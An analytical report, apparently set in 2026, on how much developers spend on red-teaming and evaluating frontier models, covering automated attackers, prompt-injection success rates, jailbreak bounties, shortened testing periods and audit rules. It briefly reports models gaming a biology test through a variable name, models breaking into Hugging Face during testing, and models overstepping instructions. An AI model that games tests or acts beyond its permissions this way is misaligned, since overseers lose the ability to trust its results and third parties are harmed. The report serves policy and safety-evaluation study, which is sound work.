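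A developer's existing trained testers are usually less capable than its newest model because they were built from older models. The developer can close this gap by training the new model itself as an attacker, but this training can only start late in the new model's development and may delay its release. Calendar time could then limit testing more than compute does. Outside testers are in a worse position if the company keeps its best attacker internal, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red to prevent criminals from using it.

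The need to renew the tester changes how a testing budget works. Let T be the compute for training a tester, q the compute for one test scenario, and n the number of scenarios. The total is

B = T + n × q

The rule of three concerns only n. If an old tester is still good enough, T is zero and the budget depends on the number and cost of the tests. If the developer needs a new tester for each model, the budget includes T every time, even when n stays the same.

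Suppose, for illustration, that training a tester takes 10^25 FLOP and running one scenario takes 10^18 FLOP (a million tokens at 10^12 FLOP each). Training the tester then takes as much compute as running ten million scenarios. A developer with 10^24 FLOP could run a million scenarios with an existing model but could not train the new tester. A developer with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could train one and still run 20 million scenarios. Larger developers can therefore do a kind of testing that smaller developers and most outside evaluators cannot, however efficiently they use their queries.

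### What OpenAI disclosed about the cost

OpenAI has not published how many operations, chips or dollars it took to train GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues write that the total compute was "roughly similar" to what OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Elsewhere they put it on the same scale as some of the company's largest runs of this type. They call GPT-Red's training run the largest for safety that any developer has documented.

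This is a comparison with one stage of training, and it leaves out pretraining. Let P be the compute for pretraining and R the compute for reinforcement learning, and ignore any smaller stages. If training GPT-Red took about R, its share of a production model's whole training compute is

R / (P + R)

This would be 5 percent if reinforcement learning made up a twentieth of the total, and 50 percent if it made up half. OpenAI published neither P nor R in its accounts of GPT-Red, so readers cannot tell from them which figure is closer to the company's.

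Even with those numbers, the ratio would depend on what one counts:

- GPT-Red began with GPT-5.5's abilities. Its own run did not have to pay for them, but a developer without such a model would.
- Self-play trains and runs the defenders as well as the attacker. OpenAI does not say how much of the total went to each.
- The run included ordinary training tasks to preserve general abilities, which are neither testing nor safety work.
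- OpenAI also trained several earlier attackers over about six months, with increasing amounts of compute, and later used GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6. The statement about a single run does not give the total for all this work.

GPT-Red finds failures, but OpenAI built it mainly to supply attacks for training more robust models. The cost therefore covers both testing and defence, so counting all of it as testing would overstate OpenAI's testing budget. Excluding it entirely would leave out the most expensive part of the tester.

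OpenAI's statement shows that a developer was willing to put as much compute into an attacker as into a major stage of training a commercial product, but not that this was the right amount. Wallace and colleagues report no results for versions of GPT-Red trained with half or twice the compute, so their work gives no scaling exponent for the tester. A developer could always set the tester's compute equal to its reinforcement-learning compute, which would tie the budget to that one stage of training, but the evidence for such a rule would be a single successful project.

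### One kind of failure and one developer

Almost all the measured success concerns prompt injection. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red to get forbidden answers out of models, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less practice at this and at attacks that use images or several messages. Prompt injection suits automated training because a program can often check whether the attack worked. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model is hiding an ability, or whether its advice would really help someone build a weapon. In such cases, self-play could reward an attacker for fooling the judge, so the same compute might produce a much less useful tester.

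GPT-5.6 was also less robust on tests further from its training. Wallace and colleagues kept particularly strong attacks, some entire datasets and all agentic programming tasks out of training. On these tests the model resisted between just over half and 89 percent of attacks, compared with 99.95 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The researchers chose some of these attacks because they were hard, so the figures aren't estimates of how often ordinary attacks succeed. They show how much a success rate can depend on which attacks the tester uses.

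OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-Red and measured the results. It also developed GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against other OpenAI models. GPT-Red's main targets are OpenAI models too, so it may share their weaknesses and miss attacks that a different kind of model would find. The capability-gap study is stronger in this respect because its attacker-target pairs covered several model families, but its attackers had no training like GPT-Red's.

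An independent check would run attackers from several developers against the same target, each with the same budget. If the others found failures that GPT-Red missed, some of the money for another large training run might be better spent on a more varied group of testers. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. Anthropic also has an automated red-teaming system, so at least two developers could supply attackers for such a comparison.

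## What developers report spending on red-teaming, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

AI companies describe much of their testing in system cards, which they publish with a new model to report its abilities, risks and test results. Some cards give the number of testers, the time they had or the number of attacks. OpenAI's figures show that its pool of outside testers grew quickly between 2023 and 2025, but more slowly than frontier training compute. For its 2026 flagship, OpenAI emphasised automated attacks, which are hard to compare with the earlier figures.

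### Testers, hours and attacks

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June and tested the model at several stages of its training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers.

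OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts more weight on automated attacks. Its safety overview and robustness chapter report results from 1,810 indirect prompt injections selected by Gray Swan, a company that develops security tests for AI, and from more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. OpenAI based the tasks on its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent, to see how often the new model would overstep its instructions. Neither the overview nor the chapter gives the number of testers or hours.

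In 2025 Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, on new safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited researchers from the previous year's programme and opened applications to others, with a closing date of 18 May (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its system card's description of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants and a 16-hour limit, so the total was at most 512 hours if no one took part in both. These hours are not comparable with the 9,000 for GPT-5 because the exercise measured how much the model helps experts, not how well its safeguards resist attack.

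In the table, "unknown" means that there was no figure reliable enough to compare, not that the developer refused to publish one.

| Model | People | Time | Attacks or tasks | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Over 50 outside experts | Six months, according to the press | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Over 100 external red-teamers | About 16 weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
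| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Unknown | Bounty open until 18 May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Over 400 external testers | Over 9,000 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | 1,810 attacks and over 54,000 simulated tasks | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Two groups of 16 in one exercise | Up to 16 hours each | Unknown | Unknown |
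| Gemini 4 (late 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only OpenAI's headcounts for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the same unit. They rose from 50 to 400 in 29 months, a growth rate of about 2.4-fold a year. If training compute for frontier models grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it rose about 49-fold over the same period. The headcount then grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.53:

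49^0.53 ≈ 8

This exponent is a rough description of three models. Each headcount is a minimum, and the calculation assumes that training compute followed the industry trend because OpenAI has not published figures for GPT-4o or GPT-5. Headcount is also a weak measure of effort. GPT-5's testers averaged about 22 hours each, and 50 experts who each spent 180 hours on GPT-4 would have matched their total hours.

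At an assumed $100 an hour, 9,000 hours cost $900,000, a little under 1 percent of a $100 million training run. This estimate excludes the cost of OpenAI's own staff and any computing power used for red-teaming.

The other entries are not comparable enough to calculate a growth rate. The six months for GPT-4 are the whole period OpenAI allowed for safety testing, while the 16 weeks for GPT-4o cover only external red-teaming. We also cannot convert 1,810 attacks into hours, because a program can try in minutes what might take a person all day.

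The 54,000 simulated tasks were ordinary work rather than attacks, so they are useful for estimating how often a failure occurs in such work. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in them could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks. That limit holds only if the new tasks resemble those of OpenAI's employees.

Outside assessments do not supply the missing spending figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and ranks OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The grade is based on six indicators, including the quality of elicitation and whether a company has bug bounties, but none measures how many hours or how much computing power a company used.

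### Work that goes into building tests

Counts of red-teamers also leave out the people who write and maintain the tests. OpenAI retired at least seven evaluations in Astra's system card, four of them because recent models had reached the top of the scale. It introduced three biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the scores that would cause concern. Twelve experts with PhDs took another biology test to provide a human baseline.

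One of the retired tests had a flaw in how it measured the model's skill in biology, which extra runs would not have fixed. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many correct answers there were. Some versions of the model worked out from the name of a variable in the test environment that there was only one.

These costs depend on how quickly models become too capable for existing tests. A count of attacks does not include them, and a larger training run raises them only if the resulting model is capable enough to need new tests.

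### More attempts for the same result

With the same set of attacks, failures were harder to find in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's attacks had an estimated success rate of 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra. If attempts are independent, a single attempt succeeds about 2.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 percent against Astra, and an attacker would need about 53 attempts per scenario to reach 27 percent against Astra, 3.5 times as many as against GPT-5.6 Sol. The true number is probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and once attacks on those have succeeded, further attempts find fewer failures.

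The change was larger against OpenAI's own automated attacks, which are based on its attacker model GPT-Red. The share of indirect prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so the average number of queries per successful attack rose 18-fold, from about 27 to about 480.

OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks of this general type, which helps explain the difference between 3.5-fold and 18-fold. To find a fixed number of failures, a developer would have to increase its testing budget by very different amounts depending on the attacks, even for the same two models.

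Tests built from old attacks are also biased against older models. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI notes that lower scores are expected for the older models, because attackers designed the prompts to get past them. To check whether Astra's robustness extended to new attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data.

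OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that adapt over several messages, and plotted the results against the number of attempts. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This curve is more useful than a single attack success rate because it shows how the result changes with the number of attempts. If several developers used the same attackers and published such curves, readers could compare their models at equal testing budgets.

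### Anthropic's automated system against its bug bounty

Anthropic has made the most direct comparison of human and automated effort. In February 2026 it published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, alongside the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* described one goal as automated red-teaming that would go beyond the company's bug bounties. Anthropic's target is for the method to outperform the "collective contributions" of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme by 1 January 2027.

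On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had compared its automated system with bounties it ran from 20 April to 11 September on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. These classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

Anthropic compared the system's results with the best human submissions on eight questions from the bounties, for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic's test was whether the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from the bounties, and it judged that they were.

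Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions recur with related classifiers. But there was only one tie, so the system beat the best human submission against all three generations on seven of the questions. If each question had been a coin toss, the system would win all seven once in 128 times.

It is less clear how far the result extends, because Anthropic didn't say in its short announcement whether the system had access to the human submissions or to classifier details that participants lacked. Either would make the contest uneven, although a developer looking for flaws has good reason to use such information.

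The best submission for each pair is also only part of what a crowd contributes. A hundred people may find a hundred different weaknesses, and the 99 less impressive ones still need fixing. Anthropic's judgement of the findings as a whole addresses this, but the company made that judgement itself and had not yet published the detailed account it promised.

All the questions concerned biological weapons, and participants knew what they were trying to extract. The result is good evidence that Anthropic can replace much of the human work of attacking one well-defined set of safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether a system of this kind would notice a problem nobody had asked it to look for.

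### The price of a finding

Anthropic published how long the system took but not what it cost. Some figures for human testers are available from an earlier challenge, in which participants tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards at eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. That averages $13,750 per successful team, with one successful team for about every 75,000 chats.

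Anthropic's cost was low partly because it paid only for success. If each participant spent ten hours and valued an hour at $50, their work was worth about $170,000 in total, three times what Anthropic paid. A bounty budget can therefore understate the effort that went into the search.

Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward for jailbreaks. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of topics. C# Corner reports a maximum of $25,000 for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet bounty the next year. Actual payments may have been lower than these maximums. The increase may mean that Anthropic expected universal jailbreaks to become harder to find, but it could also have raised the reward just to attract more people.

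Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the challenge's average payment of $13,750 buys about 344 million tokens, enough for a system to write 2,000 tokens a second for about 48 hours. A system that found one comparable jailbreak with fewer tokens would cost less than the average payment. This comparison ignores the cost of input tokens, and Anthropic's own cost of running a model is presumably below the price it charges customers.

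The cost of building the system could matter more. If it were $5 million, a figure used only for illustration, it would add about $208,000 to the cost of each finding if the system produced 24 findings, and $5,000 if it produced 1,000. Paying people may be cheaper if new safeguards soon make the system obsolete, because the cost is then spread over few findings. Automation has the advantage if the system works on many models.

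Speed matters regardless of price, because finding a flaw in two days lets a developer fix it before release, while a bounty that takes months may end after the model is in use. The October result implies a large saving in calendar time, but not necessarily in money.

### Shorter testing periods

The value of that speed has been disputed since April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some evaluators had less than a week for new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" and called for more caution.

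*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing (2025)*, a newspaper report, cites eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said tests had become shorter and less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks. OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

Both accounts can be true. A developer that cuts red-teaming from 26 weeks to one can still make the same number of attempts if it makes 26 times as many each week. Automation can easily achieve that for attacks that a program can write and score. Anthropic's result supports OpenAI's argument for attacks of this kind, since Anthropic's system matched or beat months of human effort in a day or two.

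Other work is harder to shorten. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days in the exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can shorten the exercise, but it still has to find qualified participants and have experts grade the results. Mowshowitz doubts that even the present method would catch a sudden advance before it happened.

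Testers also need time to think about surprising results and design follow-up tests. A company that schedules a week may finish every planned evaluation but have no time for these follow-up tests.

Testing periods have not shortened with every model. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The delay added time for safety work overall, but OpenAI did not say how much of it went to testing.

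OpenAI has also moved some of the work to after release. Its new monitoring system checks Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, which OpenAI says has a "significant compute cost". This is safety compute but not a testing budget, and it grows with how much people use the model. Monitoring can catch failures that short tests miss, but only once the model is in use.

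### Measures that could settle the dispute

The number of distinct serious failures found per dollar or hour of work is a better measure for comparing the two sides than calendar time or the number of attempts. Calendar time ignores how many people and machines were working, and a program can inflate the number of attempts by repeating one idea a million times. Counting distinct serious failures requires a common standard for "serious" and a way to recognise when two attacks exploit the same weakness.

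Even when developers report testing hours, incomplete reporting can make the figure useless. A published account of the 2025 testing of ChatGPT agent, which lets OpenAI's model carry out tasks online, describes 16 researchers with PhDs and 40 hours of testing, but leaves unclear whether each researcher had 40 hours or they shared them. Outside testers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Assuming the same researchers made all the submissions, each attack that exceeded the thresholds took an average of 40 hours of work if they had 40 hours each, or 2.5 hours if they had 40 hours in total.

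A developer could use failures found per unit of effort to judge whether automation is efficient, but not whether a short test is enough. Suppose a model has 50 serious failures. A fast automated campaign finds 40 of them in five days, and a slow campaign finds 48 in 26 weeks. The fast campaign finds about 30 times as many failures a day but misses ten, while the slow one misses two. Whether the extra months are worth it depends on the harm that the additional eight failures could do.

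The measure that could decide the dispute is therefore the share of serious failures that testing misses. One way to estimate it is to compare two independent searches. If one finds a failures, the other finds b, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly

a × b / m

This method comes from wildlife research, where biologists use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose an automated system finds 40 failures and a bounty finds 30. If 20 failures appear in both sets, the estimated total is 60, of which the two searches have found 50. If only five appear in both, the estimated total is 240, of which they have found 65. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy failures. Anthropic could make this calculation from its bounties and its automated system if it counted the distinct weaknesses each had found.

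Developers can also look at what others find after release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic judged that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company, under export controls, to suspend the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak prompted the order and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

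The card had allowed for the possibility of such a jailbreak, but the jailbreak still shows that Anthropic's testing missed an important failure. Figures for hours or attempts would not have revealed this. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model. That is encouraging, but its significance depends on how hard people had looked, and a widely used model attracts many more attackers than an obscure one.

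Failures found after release also come too late to guide testing of the same model. A controlled trial would be faster. A developer could plant known failures in a model, as Canale proposed, and give it to two teams, one using automated attackers for a week and the other using human experts for several months. If the first team found as large a share of the planted failures as the second, including kinds its attackers weren't built to find, OpenAI's case for shorter testing would be much stronger.

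## Time, access and compute given to outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators are limited by time and access as well as money. The developer decides when they get a model, how many queries they can send and whether they see the version without safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice covers these conditions in some detail, while the new audit rules in the United States mostly require companies to have an auditor.

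### Limits that testers described in July 2026

Some evaluators told Axios that developers had cut their pre-release access to new models from weeks to days. Testing groups often share one connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts. The groups soon reach the limit and cannot finish large evaluations before the release date.

A short deadline makes a shared limit much worse. Let r be the number of tokens a minute that the connection allows, d the number of days and k the number of groups sharing it. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each group gets

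r × 1,440 × d / k tokens

Suppose a developer sets a limit of one million tokens a minute, and five outside groups share it for five days. Each group gets 1.44 billion tokens. If one attempt at a week-long task takes 5 billion tokens, in line with AISI's measurements, no group can finish even one. In four weeks, each group could finish one attempt, or eight if it had the full limit to itself. By the rule of three, a group needs 300 attempts, all failures, to conclude that the model's success rate is below about 1 percent. Running that many in four weeks would take 37 million tokens a minute. In this hypothetical example, extra days help little unless the developer also raises the limit.

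The cost of building tests is rising too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but the model would probe systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. The week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing.

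Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", Chan said. An evaluator who objects to a three-day test could lose access to the next model, while the developer faces no penalty for offering so little time.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that the days before release are no longer the most important time to test, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or in the company's own evaluations. Testing earlier would reduce the time pressure before release, but evaluators would need months of access to models that developers guard more closely than their finished products.

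### Evaluations by AISI and METR

AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is Canal's estimate for the cheapest single flaw. The $168 presumably leaves out AISI's work on the network, so running a test can cost much less than building one.

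Because every completed run succeeded, AISI did not need many runs to show that the models had the ability. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes far more runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the same network, but how strongly this suggests that it couldn't depends on how many attempts and tokens it had. A setup error also gave the newer models more starting access than AISI intended. Evaluators need time to find and correct such errors, and a few days of testing may not be enough.

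METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, drew on examples that the public did not see. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Sending the model more queries would not have led METR to this view. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A larger budget would help METR detect one only if it paid for better methods.

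### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that those following the Code are complying with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, but Meta said it would not sign.

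Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the part on testing. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give its evaluation teams the following resources.

| Resource | What the team must have | Figure in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluations | At least 20 business days, given as an example that suits most risks and methods |
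| Staff | Adequate numbers, with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk | None for the size of the team |
| Compute | Enough for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats | None |
| Engineering | Enough to find bugs and refusals that make the model look less able than it is | None |
| Access | Adequate access, where appropriate including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | None |

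Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, on the same terms. The Code exempts a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, judged partly by its benchmark scores. It also exempts a developer that searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator. That developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

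After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the first exception. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it must not train its models on their tests without permission. The last rule protects what evaluators spend on tests. If a developer trained on a benchmark that Canal had built from $100,000 flaws, Canal would have to buy new flaws.

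None of these amounts depends on training compute. The word "adequate" still sets some limits, because the Code also says what the evaluations must achieve. Testers must at least match the skill of realistic attackers in bringing out a model's abilities, and give the model the tools it would have in normal use. By AISI's figures, an attempt at a week-long task takes about a thousand times as many tokens as an attempt at an hour-long one. A compute budget that was adequate for a model limited to hour-long tasks would therefore be far too small for a successor that could do week-long ones. The requirement depends on what a model can do and who might misuse it, so a developer with a very large but unremarkable model could meet it with few resources.

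The time requirement is less flexible in practice, because a company can point to the 20 days. Four working weeks is much more than the few days that some testers described to Axios, but it is short compared with the time available to the attackers that the Code expects developers to keep out of their systems. The Code describes a threat roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Over three months, ten people would work about 650 person-days, compared with 100 for the team of five evaluators in the Code's example. The comparison is loose, because those attackers are trying to steal the model rather than get past its safeguards, and the Code has no similar estimate for people who misuse a model.

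Developers have to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, what access and other resources they gave to their own evaluators and to outside ones. The Office could use these reports to compare companies and check whether testing budgets keep up with training runs. The public will learn much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce risk. CSET criticises this as too little for outside scrutiny.

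### Industry's objections to the drafts

The second draft of the Code went further than the final text. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to making developers commit to "a specific percentage of engineering hours", apparently for risk assessment. This was the closest the Code came to a fixed share, although it was a share of staff time. The paper does not name the company behind it.

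The paper argues that a quota of hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation, and gives red-teaming as an example. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system supports this, since it equaled or beat the results of much longer bounties in only a day or two. A company that automated its testing this way could test more and still miss the quota. But a regulator can count hours, whereas a company and a regulator can disagree about what testing is adequate.

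The same paper objects to giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, compute budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It says selected assessors usually get access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It suggests relying instead on work after release, such as bug bounties and outside research.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the register that names no company, asks the Commission to make outside assessment before release optional. The Code would encourage it only if three conditions held:

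- the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones
- the developer lacked the expertise to assess them
- the developer could find qualified assessors

The second condition would exempt most of the largest developers, which employ many of the leading experts. It is based on the idea that outside evaluators substitute for missing skills, but they also provide a valuable check by someone with no stake in the release. The paper argues more convincingly that few experts can do this work and that there is no settled way to judge them. It also notes that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing.

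The Commission dropped the percentage of engineering hours from the final text. It required "adequate" access and told developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. It kept compute budgets, staffing and engineering support, and it kept outside evaluation before release, with the two exceptions. The final text lists bug bounties among the suggested ways to monitor a model after release, in addition to the earlier evaluations.

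### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The state House approved it 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers do not need an audit until 2028.

Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with earlier laws, under which regulators rely mainly on what developers write about themselves.

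The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but no minimum number of hours, staff, tests or operations. The law sets how often an audit takes place and leaves its size to the developer and the auditor, unless state guidance adds more detail before 2028.

How deep an audit goes will depend largely on what the developer has promised. The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks that includes its approach to third-party evaluations. If a developer promised in its framework to spend 1 percent of training compute on red-teaming, an auditor could check whether it had done so, provided there was an agreed way to count the compute. A developer that promised only to test "appropriately" would be much easier to audit and might do much less testing.

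These harms are also too rare for an auditor to measure by counting failures. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Auditors will instead have to judge whether the developer's methods would reveal such a risk. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and a longer audit with outdated methods may find little more than a short one.

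The penalties give developers only a weak reason to pay for thorough audits. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit duty. A developer that skipped its audit would also damage its reputation, but one that bought a cheap audit might avoid both consequences.

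### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now uses for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed through Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over frontier models:

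1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

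The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms similarly.

In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same day, each will announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

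The companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors will check. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, although they would then be judging their own work. Choosing auditors this early also means a company must agree on at least an initial fee and scope without knowing how much there will be to examine.

For now, the only measurable commitment on outside audits is to hire an auditor. Stan points out that there is no date by which auditors must finish, and the December commitments don't set a number of staff, days or tests either. A company would meet the deadline whether its auditor read its records for two weeks or spent six months attacking its models. The accord also provides for regular meetings at which the signatories will develop standards and best practices, which could eventually include a minimum depth for audits.

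### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, outlines a law with five elements:

- a duty for developers to assess the risks of their models
- compulsory tests and audits
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the whole job of building better AI systems, which is known as full recursive self-improvement
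- control over how fast the most advanced AI develops

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators earlier in the autumn and has begun working with them. Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps. The accord's third layer also has an outsider check the company's controls, but as Mascellino describes it, an auditor could meet that requirement without working inside the company.

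Employee-like access could remove several of the limits that testers described to Axios. An embedded evaluator could start testing during training, as Hobbhahn wants, instead of waiting for a finished model. The evaluator could also see monitoring records and internal discussions that outsiders normally miss. But this access would not automatically come with a large compute budget, because employees compete for computing power too. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely turned down requests for compute from OpenAI's own superalignment team.

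An evaluator who works inside a company for months may also become less independent of it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a safeguard that Anthropic proposed in a legislative framework. Companies would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. This would partly address Chan's complaint, because evaluators who didn't need a developer's goodwill to get their next assignment could insist on more time.

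In an earlier essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse their release if they fail technical tests and audits. That power could change the size of testing budgets even if the law set no amount. At present, a developer can release a model when the evaluators' time runs out, even if they haven't finished. If release required a completed evaluation, each day of waiting would cost the developer money, so it would have good reason to give evaluators a faster connection and more staff. But it might also press for easier tests, so the regulator would need to control what counts as complete.

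Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Under such a law, Illinois could keep its annual audits and add requirements for their depth.

### Who must test, and how much

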